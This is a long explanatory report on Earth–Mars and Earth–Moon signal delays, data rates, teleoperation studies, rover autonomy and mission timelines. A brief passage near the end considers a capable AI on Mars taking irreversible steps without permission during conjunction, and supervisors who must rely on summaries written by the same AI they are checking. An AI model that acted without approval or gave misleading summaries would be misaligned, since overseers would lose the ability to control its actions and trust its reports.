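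During a pause, spacecraft do work that needs no new commands. JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet* describes the plans for the 2021 pause, when the Curiosity rover would measure weather and radiation and the InSight lander would record marsquakes. The spacecraft store most of their data and send it afterwards.

For a company testing a prototype, conjunction comes at a convenient time. If the planets' orbits were circular, it would fall about 16 months after a ship on a Hohmann transfer left Earth, and seven and a half months after it arrived. By then a six-month test would be over and the engineers would be building the successor, so they would lose only two weeks of follow-up contact with the prototype. A working mine would have to run for those two weeks without commands from Earth, or stop safely.

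#### A relay to one side

A relay well away from the line between Earth and Mars could end the blackout. It could sit, for example, near L4 or L5, the points on Mars's orbit 60 degrees ahead of and behind the planet, where a spacecraft keeps pace with Mars. The NASA study *Deep Space Relay Terminals for Mars Superior Conjunction* found that relays there could keep suitable lines of sight for very long periods. With Mars exactly behind the Sun, a signal would travel 1.52 AU to the relay and another 2.20 AU to Earth, which takes 31 minutes instead of 21 on the direct path.

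A relay on Earth's orbit around the Sun, 60 degrees from Earth, would shorten the detour to 27 minutes. *Two-Leg Deep Space Relay Architectures* (2022) finds that switching between such a relay and antennas on Earth, depending on which has the clearer view, would keep the Sun at least 11 degrees from the line of sight as seen from Mars and at least 17 degrees as seen from Earth or the relay.

ESA's *New concept may enhance Earth-Mars communication* describes relays much closer to Mars. Ion engines would hold them in positions that gravity alone would not allow. To appear two degrees from the Sun at conjunction, a relay would have to be about 13 million km to one side of Mars. That would add only about 45 seconds to the signal delay, but the engines would need propellant.

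### Why distance slows the data

A radio beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so the same dish collects a quarter of the power. The receiver needs a certain amount of energy to distinguish each bit from background noise, so the transmitter must take four times as long to send each one. The data rate therefore falls with the square of the distance. Mars is 7.3 times as far away at its farthest as at its nearest, which cuts the same equipment's data rate to about one fifty-fourth. From the Moon, that equipment could send about a million times as much data per second as from Mars at its farthest.

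Voss and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.5 megabits per second (Mbps) as the typical data rate of the Mars relay network when Mars is farthest from Earth. The network is also ageing. The orbiter MAVEN, which had carried the second-largest share of the data, went silent in December 2025, and NASA gave up on it in June 2026. Three other orbiters have made up the loss so far, with Mars Express as a backup. From February to May 2026, the three relayed a total of about 3,200 megabits a day, slightly more than they and MAVEN had averaged before. But one of them, Odyssey, has been at Mars since 2001. JPL's *Engineers Keep an Eye on Fuel Supply of NASA's Oldest Mars Orbiter* reports an estimate that its fuel would last at least through 2025.

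In September, NASA (2026) awarded the rocket company Blue Origin a contract worth up to about $700 million for a new relay orbiter. Blue Origin must deliver it by the end of 2028, and NASA expects it to be in service by 2030. The relay needs a launch window too, so a delay of a few months could set it back two years. Engineers can make some improvements without waiting for a window, and have already reprogrammed the radios on MAVEN and Europe's Trace Gas Orbiter in flight to use more efficient codes.

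Voss and colleagues expect that moving to a higher radio frequency range, called Ka-band, would give about ten times the present data rate with the same antenna and transmitter power. With a 12-metre folding antenna and other improvements, they expect up to 500 Mbps.

#### Lasers

A laser beam spreads much less than a radio beam because its wavelength is far shorter, so more of its power reaches the receiver. NASA tested a laser link between 2023 and 2025 with equipment on Psyche, a spacecraft bound for an asteroid. The link reached 267 Mbps at 31 million km, according to JPL's *NASA's Deep Space Communications Demo Exceeds Project Expectations* (2025). Voss and colleagues report 8 Mbps in fairly good conditions at 2.7 AU, which is about as far as Mars gets from Earth.

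If the data rate had fallen with the square of the distance, it would have dropped from 267 Mbps to 1.5 Mbps at 2.7 AU. The actual drop was probably smaller because the equipment could send no more than 267 Mbps, even when more light reached Earth than that rate required. Mars never comes as close as 31 million km, but by the same inverse-square rule, a laser that sends 8 Mbps when Mars is farthest away could still reach its maximum rate when Mars is nearest.

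Bad weather sometimes closed the ground stations during the test, so Voss and colleagues recommend using lasers alongside radio. Penot and Balakrishnan (2026) point out that lasers alone would not end the interruptions at conjunction, although one relay in orbit around the Sun could.

### A terabyte a day

Suppose the cameras and vibration sensors at a site on Mars produce a terabyte of inspection data a day. A terabyte is 8 million megabits, so sending all of it would take 93 Mbps around the clock. According to Penot and Balakrishnan, NASA has asked companies to submit proposals for a continuous 100 Mbps service, which the table includes.

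| Link from Mars to Earth | Data rate | Time to send one day's data |
|---|---|---|
| Present relay, upper end of the typical range at the greatest distance | 0.5 Mbps | 185 days |
| Laser, at the rate tested at 2.7 AU | 8 Mbps | 11.6 days |
| Service that NASA has requested | 100 Mbps | 22 hours |
| Proposed radio with a 12-metre antenna | Up to 500 Mbps | 4.4 hours |

These times assume that the link never stops. At the 3,200 megabits a day the real network carried in early 2026, one terabyte would take almost seven years to send. The laser test delivered 13.6 terabits (1.7 terabytes) over its 65 sessions, less than two days of the site's output.

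A half-year test would produce about 183 terabytes. Sending the data to Earth would take 93 years at 0.5 Mbps and almost six years at 8 Mbps. The improved machine could leave Earth 26 months after the first, so its designers would have to work without most of the raw data, however quickly they could analyse it.

The link from the site to the orbiter, which now carries at most 2 Mbps, also needs improvement. Voss and colleagues calculate that a Ka-band link with a small steerable antenna on the ground could carry 64 Mbps. At that rate, a terabyte would need 35 hours of contact, so the site would need a larger antenna or several orbiters at once.

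Processing the data on Mars would save far more time. A computer at the site could examine the images and recordings, then send only measurements and examples of anything unusual. If that came to a thousandth of the total, a day's report would take 4.4 hours by radio at 0.5 Mbps, or 17 minutes by laser at 8 Mbps. Switching from the radio to the laser without processing the data would reduce the transmission time only 16-fold. If the site already had a powerful enough computer, engineers could install the software by radio without waiting for a launch window.

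The computer might leave out the detail that explained a failure, because nobody had programmed it to look for that. The site should therefore keep the raw data so that engineers can request any part of it later. For the failed bearing, they might want the last hour of vibration recordings. Three sensors that each take 50,000 two-byte readings a second would produce about 1.1 gigabytes in that hour. Sending the recordings to Earth would take less than five hours of transmission, even at 0.5 Mbps.

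## Driving lunar robots from Earth

A radio signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a person on Earth can steer a machine there by watching the pictures it sends back, seeing the result of each command before giving the next. Engineers call this teleoperation. The delay has little effect on driving, but it makes fitting small parts together extremely slow.

### The Lunokhod rovers

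Soviet engineers began driving the first rover on another world, Lunokhod 1, in November 1970. According to Spaceflight Histories, two crews of five men from the missile-defence corps alternated every two hours. One man steered with a joystick while the others navigated, pointed the antenna, monitored the rover and gave the orders.

The driver saw only still images, which the cameras sent every 7 to 20 seconds, and the rover could travel up to eight metres before the next one arrived. If a rock came into view just after the camera took an image, the next might be 20 seconds away. That image took 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, and the command to stop took as long to get back. Even a driver who reacted instantly might therefore stop the rover about 23 seconds after the rock appeared, and the distance to the Moon accounted for less than three of those seconds.

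Lunokhod 1 covered 10.5 km in 322 days, or 33 metres a day. Lunokhod 2, which landed in January 1973, averaged ten times that, covering 39 km in 117 days. (The distance was first reported as 37 km, according to The Planetary Society's *Trundling Across the Moon*.) At eight metres in 20 seconds, or 1.4 km/h, 39 km takes 27 hours. Lunokhod 2 spent most of its time parked, through the two-week lunar nights or while the crew took measurements and chose a route.

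Lunokhod 2 stopped transmitting on 11 May 1973. The usual account is that its drivers had taken it into a crater two days earlier, where the open lid that carried its solar panel scraped the wall and picked up soil. When the lid closed, the soil fell on the radiator and the rover overheated. Air & Space Magazine's *The Day a Soviet Moon Rover Refused to Stop* suggests another cause, based on a newly released document. After a fault before launch, engineers repeated all the tests of the communications system, which shortened its life. The drivers went much faster to make up for the lost time, which may have made an accident more likely.

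### Move and wait

An operator who steers continuously with a delay of several seconds keeps correcting errors that earlier commands have already corrected, and overshoots. Seven years before Lunokhod 1 landed, *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) described an experiment in which people grasped a block with a simple mechanical arm, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reported that most operators adopted the same method without being told to. They made a move, stopped until they could see the result, then made the next move.

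This habit makes the time for a task predictable. Leaving out a small allowance for the operator's reaction time, the formula is

task time = undelayed time + number of moves × round-trip delay

A three-second delay after each move adds ten minutes to an assembly task of 200 moves. If each move takes six seconds, as it might when a crane lowers a beam, the task goes from 20 minutes to 30. If each move takes 0.4 seconds, it goes from 80 seconds to more than 11 minutes, 8.5 times as long. An AI on Earth that chose every move instantly would still spend ten minutes waiting.

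Precise work is close to the worse of those two cases. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested three students at MIT, who controlled a mechanical arm that copied their own arm movements. They stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running a videotape from one recorder to a second 67 cm away. Although the students had practised for four and a half hours, over 360 trials the tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. By the formula, that is one wait for every 0.4 seconds that the work would take without the delay.

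Most of the time the students lost was in the final alignment. Without the delay, they could find the hole by wiggling the peg until it looked right, but they couldn't do this when each wiggle took 3.5 seconds to appear. Their hands also drifted while they waited, and even breathing could spoil a careful alignment. Sometimes they pressed the arm so hard against the table that it stuck, and they needed several rounds of moving and waiting to notice. Black recommended a brake to hold the controls still and a display showing how hard the arm was pressing.

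### What the delay costs a driver

A driver can go several metres before needing another look, so the delay slows driving much less. Litaker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies*, had eight people drive a simulated rover around the Moon's south pole using a single camera on a mast. Averaged across separate drives, their speed was 3.24 km/h with no delay and 2.56 km/h with a four-second delay. Dividing total distance by total time instead gives 3.1 and 2.0 km/h. A given distance therefore took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long with the delay, depending on which averages are used.

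Most of the loss came from stopping. While moving, the rover averaged almost the same speed with the delay as without it, but the drivers braked 3,873 times instead of 453. They did not hit significantly more rocks. Slopes gave them the most trouble. By the time they saw the wheels lose their grip, the rover had already slid, so "reacting to a slip was nearly impossible," according to the study.

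In a second round of tests, the average speed was 2.03 km/h with a six-second delay and 1.76 km/h with an eight-second delay. The routes differed from those in the first round, and the operators had more training and a display of the paths the rover could take, so the two rounds are only roughly comparable. Even at 1.76 km/h, the rover would cover 6 km, NASA's minimum for a day, in under three and a half hours. But with the eight-second delay, one operator flipped the rover in a crater. Another time the rover got stuck on a crater's rim, and the operator freed it with a burst of power while an astronaut stood about five metres in front of it. The drivers estimated that a beginner would need 20 to 100 hours of training to handle some of the work and a year to handle all of it, according to the 2025 conference version by Litaker and colleagues.

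NASA tested the longer delays because its engineers had recalculated the actual round-trip delay as six to eight seconds. The extra time comes from the Deep Space Network, which NASA did not design for fast links. Apollo had a similar problem with a television camera that an operator in Houston pointed at the astronauts. Time's *The Moon* reports that nearly five seconds passed between a command and the visible response, partly because equipment on Earth had to convert the picture. A company with its own antennas and faster electronics could probably reduce the delay to close to three seconds.

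Searching is slower than following a route. In 44 trials at the University of Colorado, two operators drove a small rover around a crater-like site to look for hidden targets, with a delay of either 0.3 or 2.6 seconds. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that the longer delay increased search time by 50%. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) appears to describe the same test but gives an increase of 150%. The two would agree if the second figure is the search time with the longer delay as a percentage of the time with the shorter one.

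Companies now want to drive much faster. Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* reported that Lunar Outpost, then one of three finalists to supply NASA's next crewed rover, planned to drive its Eagle rover from Colorado at about 24 km/h. At that speed the rover would travel 20 metres in three seconds and 40 metres in six. That might be safe on a cleared road, but on rough ground the rover would have to brake for obstacles by itself. It would probably travel without a crew, because crews who rode in remotely driven rovers during simulations found it "scary". The drivers of NASA's VIPER, a rover built to look for ice near the south pole, are to send it only about 4.5 metres at a time and study new pictures before each move.

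China's Yutu-2, on the far side of the Moon since 2019, had driven only 1.6 km by September 2024, about as far as Lunokhod 2 drove every five days on average. Yutu-2 is a small science rover, so its research programme probably explains its slow pace better than signal delay does.

### Fewer waits

A predictive display lets an operator make several moves before checking the result. The screen shows a computer model of the robot, which responds to the controls at once, while the real robot receives the same commands a little later. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes a version that draws the predicted arm over the delayed video. If the display let an operator make five moves between checks, the 200-move task would need 40 waits instead of 200, reducing the waiting from ten minutes to two.

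The display works only if the model matches reality. Penin and Matsumoto (2002), in *Teleoperation With Time Delay*, warn that a robot can press too hard on an object that isn't quite where the model puts it. A robot wrist that gives way slightly under pressure can absorb small errors. Penin and Matsumoto also discuss the Roseborough dilemma, the paradox that if the model were perfect, engineers could program the whole task in advance and would not need an operator. In practice, models are good enough to avoid many waits but not to replace the operator.

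Supervised commands save even more time. The operator gives a goal, such as "put the beam on these two posts", and the robot's computer works out the movements and responds to sensor readings. If ten such commands replace the 200 moves, the total wait drops to 30 seconds, but the robot must handle small surprises itself.

Force feedback lets the operator feel what the robot touches, but with a long delay the force arrives too late and can make control worse. If the arm swings back and forth once every six seconds, a correction that arrives three seconds late pushes it in the direction it is already moving, so the swing grows. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators used both force feedback and a view of the robot to insert a sample into a slot. A round-trip delay of one second did no harm, but a delay of two seconds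 cut the success rate for that step from 90% to 65%.

### Operators closer to the robot

Moving the operator closer makes force feedback practical. European researchers tested this in METERON, a series of experiments in which astronauts on the International Space Station controlled robots on Earth. ESA's *Rock sampling from space Analog 1* (2019) describes a force-feedback control used in 2015 that moved in only one direction, and another used the following year that moved in two. In 2017 and 2018, astronauts commanded Justin, a humanoid robot in Germany.

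In the 2019 experiment ANALOG-1, Luca Parmitano drove a rover in the Netherlands and used its arm to collect rocks. His hand controller moved and turned in every direction and let him feel when the robot touched the ground. The delay averaged 0.8 seconds and sometimes reached three seconds, according to DLR's *An astronaut controls a rover on Earth* (2019). The researchers designed the control system to remain stable as the delay changed. ESA's *Astronaut Luca feeling the force, to advance rover control* reports that Parmitano finished all three sampling sites on schedule.

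Surface Avatar, the successor to METERON, tested how one astronaut could manage several robots. The astronaut could give a robot a whole task or take direct control of its arm when it had trouble. In July 2025 Jonny Kim, aboard the station, commanded four robots in Germany, including Justin and a walking robot.

A signal would take about 0.4 seconds to travel from a station about 60,000 km beyond the Moon to the far side and back, so an operator on the station could steer continuously. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people began alternating between moving and pausing only when the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds. The operator would still lose some speed and accuracy, because *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that both start to fall at delays of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds when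 people drive a robot. People at a lunar base would have almost no delay, but unlike operators on Earth, they would need a company to house and supply them.

### Work that tolerates three seconds

Sheridan and Ferrell's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a three-second round-trip delay slows different kinds of work. Work takes 1 + d/t times as long, where d is the delay and t is the time an undelayed operator works between checks. The last row of the table uses the value of t implied by Black's results, and the other rows use assumed values.

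| Work | Undelayed work between checks | Time needed, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a machine from several positions | 60 seconds | 1.05 times |
| Slow digging and levelling | 10 seconds | 1.3 times |
| Setting large parts in place | 3 seconds | 2 times |
| Fitting small parts together | 0.4 seconds | 8.5 times |

The NASA tests suggest that signal delay affects driving about as much as digging, though the figure for digging is less certain. *Exploring Latency during Long-Distance Robot-Assisted Teleoperation and Construction* (2023) examines delay with lunar surveying, excavation and site preparation in mind, but nobody has run a remotely operated digging site on the Moon. Remote assembly is also untried there, and *A Methodology to Assess the Human Factors Associated with Lunar Teleoperated Assembly* (2020) noted that nobody had attempted it on another world. A digger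 can work slowly and steadily, but if its bucket hits a buried rock, the machine may tip before the operator sees the problem, so it needs a sensor that stops the arm when the force gets too high.

An operator on Earth cannot do some jobs, however slowly the robot works, because they require reactions faster than the operator can respond. A tool that slips from a robot's grip a metre above the lunar surface lands after 1.1 seconds, before the image of it slipping reaches Earth. Catching a moving object, holding a part against a spinning cutter and recovering from a skid require a machine that reacts by itself.

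A company can make up output lost to signal delay by adding machines and operators. Three diggers that each take 1.3 times as long move more regolith than two that work without delay. Precise assembly takes 8.5 times as long, so it would need far too many extra robots, but better-designed parts would help. In Black's experiment with the plate and the peg, a larger hole saved a significant amount of time in the final alignment with the delay, but made no clear difference without it. Parts for a lunar factory should therefore have loose fits and sloping edges that guide them into place, even where a worker on Earth would hardly notice the difference.

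## Robots that must act without waiting for Earth

An operator on Earth can steer a lunar robot despite a delay of three seconds, but not a robot on Mars, where a signal's round trip averages 28 minutes. By Sheridan and Ferrell's formula, a digger on Mars that an operator must check after every ten seconds of work would take about 170 times as long as with no delay. Whether a robot must make its own decisions depends on how fast the work is and whether the robot can safely stop and wait.

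### Seven minutes to the ground

A spacecraft landing on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. NASA's Perseverance rover reached the top of the Martian atmosphere on 18 February 2021 at about 19,500 km/h and was on the ground seven minutes later. In those seven minutes, the spacecraft had to steer through the air, open a parachute, drop its heat shield, find a safe spot, fire its engines and lower the rover on cables. To find the spot, it compared pictures of the ground with a stored map, a method that had also guided a NASA craft to its sampling site on the asteroid Bennu. Signals took over 11 minutes to reach Earth that day, so when engineers in California learned that the descent had begun, Perseverance had already been on the surface for four minutes.

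Much shorter delays also matter if the spacecraft is fast enough. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos was 11 million km from Earth, so a signal took 73 seconds to go there and back, and DART covered 450 km in that time. Its camera could not separate Dimorphos from the larger asteroid beside it until about an hour before impact. Operators could have sent rough corrections during that hour, but each would have relied on an outdated picture. DART's own software steered it for the last four hours, and it hit within about 25 metres of the asteroid's centre.

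### A rover's working day

A rover can stop at any time, so its operators send it a day's work at a time. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes how this works for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

The planning cycle starts with data from Curiosity, which the rover sends through orbiters three to five times a day. The last pass whose data will reach Earth before the next planning shift is usually late in the Martian afternoon. Engineers then check the rover's health and how much of its work it finished. Scientists choose targets from the new pictures, and rover planners plot the next drive. The team turns these plans into commands and checks them. According to NASA's *Sols 3757-3758*, a shift averages six to seven hours. The uplink follows in the Martian morning. On a typical driving day, the rover examines the rocks around it, drives,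 photographs its new surroundings and sleeps between tasks to recharge.

A rover that stops at ten in the morning because a wheel slipped too much stays there until the next morning's commands arrive. The limits that trigger a stop are often strict. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance's arm halted in December 2021 because a force exceeded its limit by one newton. The paper also says that the drill's supports sometimes slip on a rock, and that recovery often takes one or more days of complicated work.

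A failure can easily delay the rover by two days. A Martian day, or sol, is 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth, so the rover's afternoon starts later each day in California and returns to the same hour about every five weeks. When the rover's data arrives late in the working day, the team would have to work through the night to have commands ready for the next Martian morning, so it usually waits until the next day to plan. Until then, the rover may do only things that won't disrupt that plan. It can monitor the weather, for example, but it can't drive away from the rocks in its latest pictures. The team calls these days restricted sols.

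### What the waiting cost Curiosity

Gaines and colleagues reviewed three of Curiosity's campaigns from 2014 and 2015 day by day. In two of them the rover explored an area of rock, and in the third, Artist's Drive, it mainly travelled.

| How Curiosity spent the day | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct progress on the campaign | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Progress, but with choices limited by a plan for several days | 2 | 4 | 4 |
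| Unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Little progress, because the team had not yet seen data from after a drive | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Campaign work postponed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Very little activity, because the team had no time to plan more | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 24 |

Curiosity made substantial progress on 35 of the 67 days. Gaines and colleagues estimate that its unused energy and waking time would have allowed another 72, 62 and 70 hours of work in the three campaigns, about three hours a day. Pahrump Hills had the smallest share of productive days, largely because seven of its nine planning shifts happened to fall in a restricted period.

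Light's travel time accounted for very little of this, at most 44 minutes of a lost day. The rest came from weekends, working hours, the orbiters' timetable and the work of writing safe commands. A night shift would have removed many of the restricted sols. The study left out drilling campaigns, so its numbers may not hold for a machine that mainly drills.

### Driving without a driver

Planners had to shorten ten of Curiosity's 27 drives in the three campaigns because they couldn't see far enough ahead in the rover's pictures. A rover that examines the ground as it goes can avoid this problem.

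Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could detect rocks with stereo cameras and steer round them, but did so for only about 5% of their driving. Opportunity drove 2.4 km this way in 14 years, according to *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023). Curiosity's share was about 6.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance's system, AutoNav, evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove in its first Martian year, and now usually evaluates over 90% of its driving.

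The 90% figure apparently includes stretches where the rover analysed the terrain but did not choose the route. Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance chose its own way round obstacles for 75% of its distance and followed a path from Earth for 23%. Even 75% is a great change. Steering itself does not slow the rover, because a second processor and a special image-processing chip let it analyse pictures while it moves. It averages 93 metres an hour when it steers itself and 82 when it follows a path from Earth.

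The farthest Opportunity drove in a day was 219 metres, in 2005. Perseverance had exceeded that distance on 37 days by August 2025. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, steering itself for all but about nine of them. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The gain over several days may matter more, because long plans hampered Curiosity so much. NASA describes a three-day plan in which Perseverance covered 510 metres without help from Earth.

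On 11 October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's total and became the most travelled vehicle on another world, with 45.22 km in 2,006 sols, as collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) reports. That is about 23 metres a day, whereas Lunokhod 2, driven from Earth, averaged 333. Perseverance's average is lower partly because it spends many days drilling and studying rocks, but even on its best day it drove only slightly farther than Lunokhod 2 did on an average day.

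### Choosing targets and filling the day

Software can also let a rover do science in the days after a drive, before scientists have seen where it is. Since 2016, the AEGIS program has let Curiosity pick out rocks in its pictures and measure them at once with a laser instrument. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that AEGIS hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% for aiming blindly.

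Cautious planning also wasted time. Nobody on Earth knows exactly how long a task on Mars will take or how much heating a motor will need first, so planners allow extra time, and the rover idles if it finishes early. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes software on board Perseverance that has rescheduled the rover's day since 5 October 2023. It recalculates the schedule when the rover wakes, or when a task fails or ends early or late. In the first stage that JPL planned, the software stretches or shrinks the timetable but keeps the tasks in order. In the second, it may reorder tasks, lengthen drives and add optional work. To save computing time, it never reconsiders a task it has already placed in the schedule, according to slides from JPL (2025).

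Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%, which is useful but much smaller than the change in driving. People still write the plan, and the software fills gaps in it.

### Routes by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned on Earth by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulders and sand ripples, and set the waypoints that human planners normally choose. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. On Mars, the rover's AutoNav system steered between the waypoints as usual.

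Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that they made minor changes. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples at one narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

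Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, says the engineers expect this method to halve the time it takes to plan a route. On many days the rover would gain nothing, because it would still wait for its morning commands. But if its pictures arrive four hours before the next uplink, a team that needs three hours instead of seven would make that uplink and avoid losing a day. Some of the staff Gaines and colleagues interviewed had suggested shorter shifts for this reason.

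An AI on Earth that did the whole planning shift in minutes, at any hour, would end restricted sols. If the rover also accepted new commands whenever an orbiter passed, every four hours, a failed step would delay it by about three hours instead of a day, and neither change would require a more intelligent rover.

### What a rover can carry

Perseverance itself could not run a model like Claude. Its main processors are RAD750s, radiation-hardened versions of a 1990s desktop chip that run at up to 200 megahertz. Hardening protects against charged particles, which can change a stored bit or destroy a circuit, but hardened chips are far slower than ordinary ones. In 2022, NASA chose the company Microchip to develop a hardened processor with at least 100 times the capacity of those then in use.

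The rover also carries a commercial Snapdragon phone chip, which once served as the radio base for its helicopter. Maimone and colleagues say the chip is more than 20 times as fast as the RAD750. Engineers now use it to compare the rover's surroundings with a map from orbit, so that small errors in the rover's position don't build up over a long drive. However, at least 46 bits of the chip's memory have become unreliable. New software avoids the known bad bits and repeats each calculation until two results match. In the first full use, on 2 February 2026, one attempt failed and the next two matched.

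Power is a harder limit for a rover. Perseverance's nuclear generator produced about 110 watts when new, while an H100 data-centre chip can draw 700. A day's output would run one H100 for less than four hours and leave nothing for driving. A factory could run two dozen of these chips on a reactor like the 20-kilowatt one for SR-1 Freedom, and its builders could bury the computers under a few metres of regolith to block most of the radiation. Small machines nearby could get their instructions from these computers by local radio with almost no delay.

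Better computers would not improve what the machines can sense. AutoNav recognises rocks and steep slopes by their shape, but it doesn't detect sand by itself, so people mark sandy areas for it to avoid. Perseverance also needs visible features on the ground, because it measures its progress by tracking them from one picture to the next. This works 99.83% of the time, but in late 2024 it failed 34 times over 75 metres of ground with few features. Those were 42% of all such failures up to December 2025. The planners eventually set the rover to keep driving as long as one check succeeded every 20 metres.

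#### One rover, no spare

Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. No one can rescue a stuck rover on Mars, so engineers are slow to give rovers more freedom to drive themselves. Perseverance landed with instructions not to drive itself up slopes of more than 16 degrees. In spring 2024, steep and rocky ground ruled out self-driving for two months. Engineers raised the limits and improved the software, and began testing the new version on Earth that November. Perseverance started using it in August 2025, with some features switched off because their tests weren't finished. The delay was partly because engineers had taken wheel motors from the full-size test rover for another experiment.

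The software took minutes to send but nine months to test. Maimone and colleagues also report that Perseverance's managers take fewer risks with small software fixes than Curiosity's, because Perseverance must still work when a future mission comes for its samples. A company with 20 identical diggers could take more risks, since it could try new software on one and lose at most a twentieth of its fleet.

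### Does delay force autonomy?

A robot must act without waiting for Earth during a landing, and whenever something else can go wrong faster than operators on Earth can respond. A furnace full of molten metal may need decisions within seconds. A digger can usually stop and wait, so the delay only lowers its output, by an amount that depends on how long it can work between checks. The last column of this table uses the three-hour wait for a reply through passing orbiters.

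| Work between checks | Time needed with a 28-minute round trip | Time needed with a three-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 170 times | 1,080 times |
| 10 minutes | 3.8 times | 19 times |
| 8 hours | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 week | 1.00 times | 1.02 times |

A digger that can work a full shift alone therefore loses little productivity because of its distance from Earth, and it would not need to be very intelligent. A company could even accept machines that work alone for only ten minutes at a time, if building four of them cost less than making one more capable. In *Self-reliant rovers for increased mission productivity*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2020) tested a more independent rover on Earth with scientists from the Curiosity team, and it stayed productive with limited contact. Extending independent work from a shift to a week gains little unless the site has no relay satellite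 overhead.

Much more capable AI on site could handle the surprises as well, and perhaps design its own repairs. Signal delay would then hardly slow the work, but it would limit how closely people could supervise it. Even if someone on Earth spotted the first bad decision immediately, a system making one decision a second would make 1,680 more before an order to stop could arrive. People could insist on approving every irreversible step, such as cutting into the only water tank. Ten approvals a day would mean nearly five hours of waiting, though the machines could do other work meanwhile. During solar conjunction, they would have to put off such steps for two weeks or take them without permission.

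The link to Earth is too slow to carry all the raw data, so the supervisors would also have to rely on summaries, perhaps written by the same AI whose decisions they were trying to check.

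## How mission years divide

Waiting for signals delays a mission by hours or days at a time, but engineers usually spend years on a spacecraft before launch. The table gives the length in years of each stage of eight missions, based on the space agencies' dates. The main result is the first sample collected, the measured effect of DART's impact, or the end of a planned survey. The return runs from the collection of the first sample to its landing on Earth. An asterisk marks an unfinished stage.

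| Mission and destination | Start to launch | Launch to arrival | Arrival to main result | Return | Share before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSIRIS-REx, asteroid Bennu | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 43% |
| Hayabusa2, asteroid Ryugu | 4.3 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 42% |
| Psyche, main-belt asteroid | 6.8 | 5.8* | 2.2* | None | 46% |
| Perseverance, Mars | 7.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None | 87% |
| Europa Clipper, moon of Jupiter | 9.3 | 5.5* | 4.4* | None | 49% |
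| Tianwen-2, asteroid 2016 HO3 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0* | 71% |
| DART, asteroid Dimorphos | 4.4 | 0.8 | 15 days | None | 83% |
| Hera, asteroid Dimorphos | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.5* | None | 65% |
| All eight | 48.8 | 21.7 | 10.6 | 5.7 | 56% |

Each mission's timeline starts on the date its agency selected or approved it, except Tianwen-2's, which starts with China's call for instruments in April 2019. Engineers had studied most of these missions for years before these dates, so the true share of time spent before launch is higher.

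Development is the longest stage for every mission in the table. If each mission had taken only one year to develop, the average total would have fallen from 10.9 years to 5.8. Even with no development time, it would have been 4.8 years. These reduced totals are optimistic, because some craft would have had to wait a long time for a launch window. The gain would also have varied a lot between missions, because Perseverance took barely a year to fly to Mars and collect its first sample, while Europa Clipper needs almost ten years after launch.

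Even after a short flight, results can take months. Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026) reports that the probe took its first sample on 5 December 2026, 18 months after launch. It had reached the asteroid in July, and the team spent the next five months studying the asteroid's rotation and rehearsing descents to different heights. After DART's impact, by contrast, telescopes on Earth could measure the change in Dimorphos's orbit within 15 days. A close look at the damage had to wait four years, until Hera arrived in November 2026. DLR's *Asteroid defence* (2026) shows Hera's camera examining the crater.

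### How late projects run

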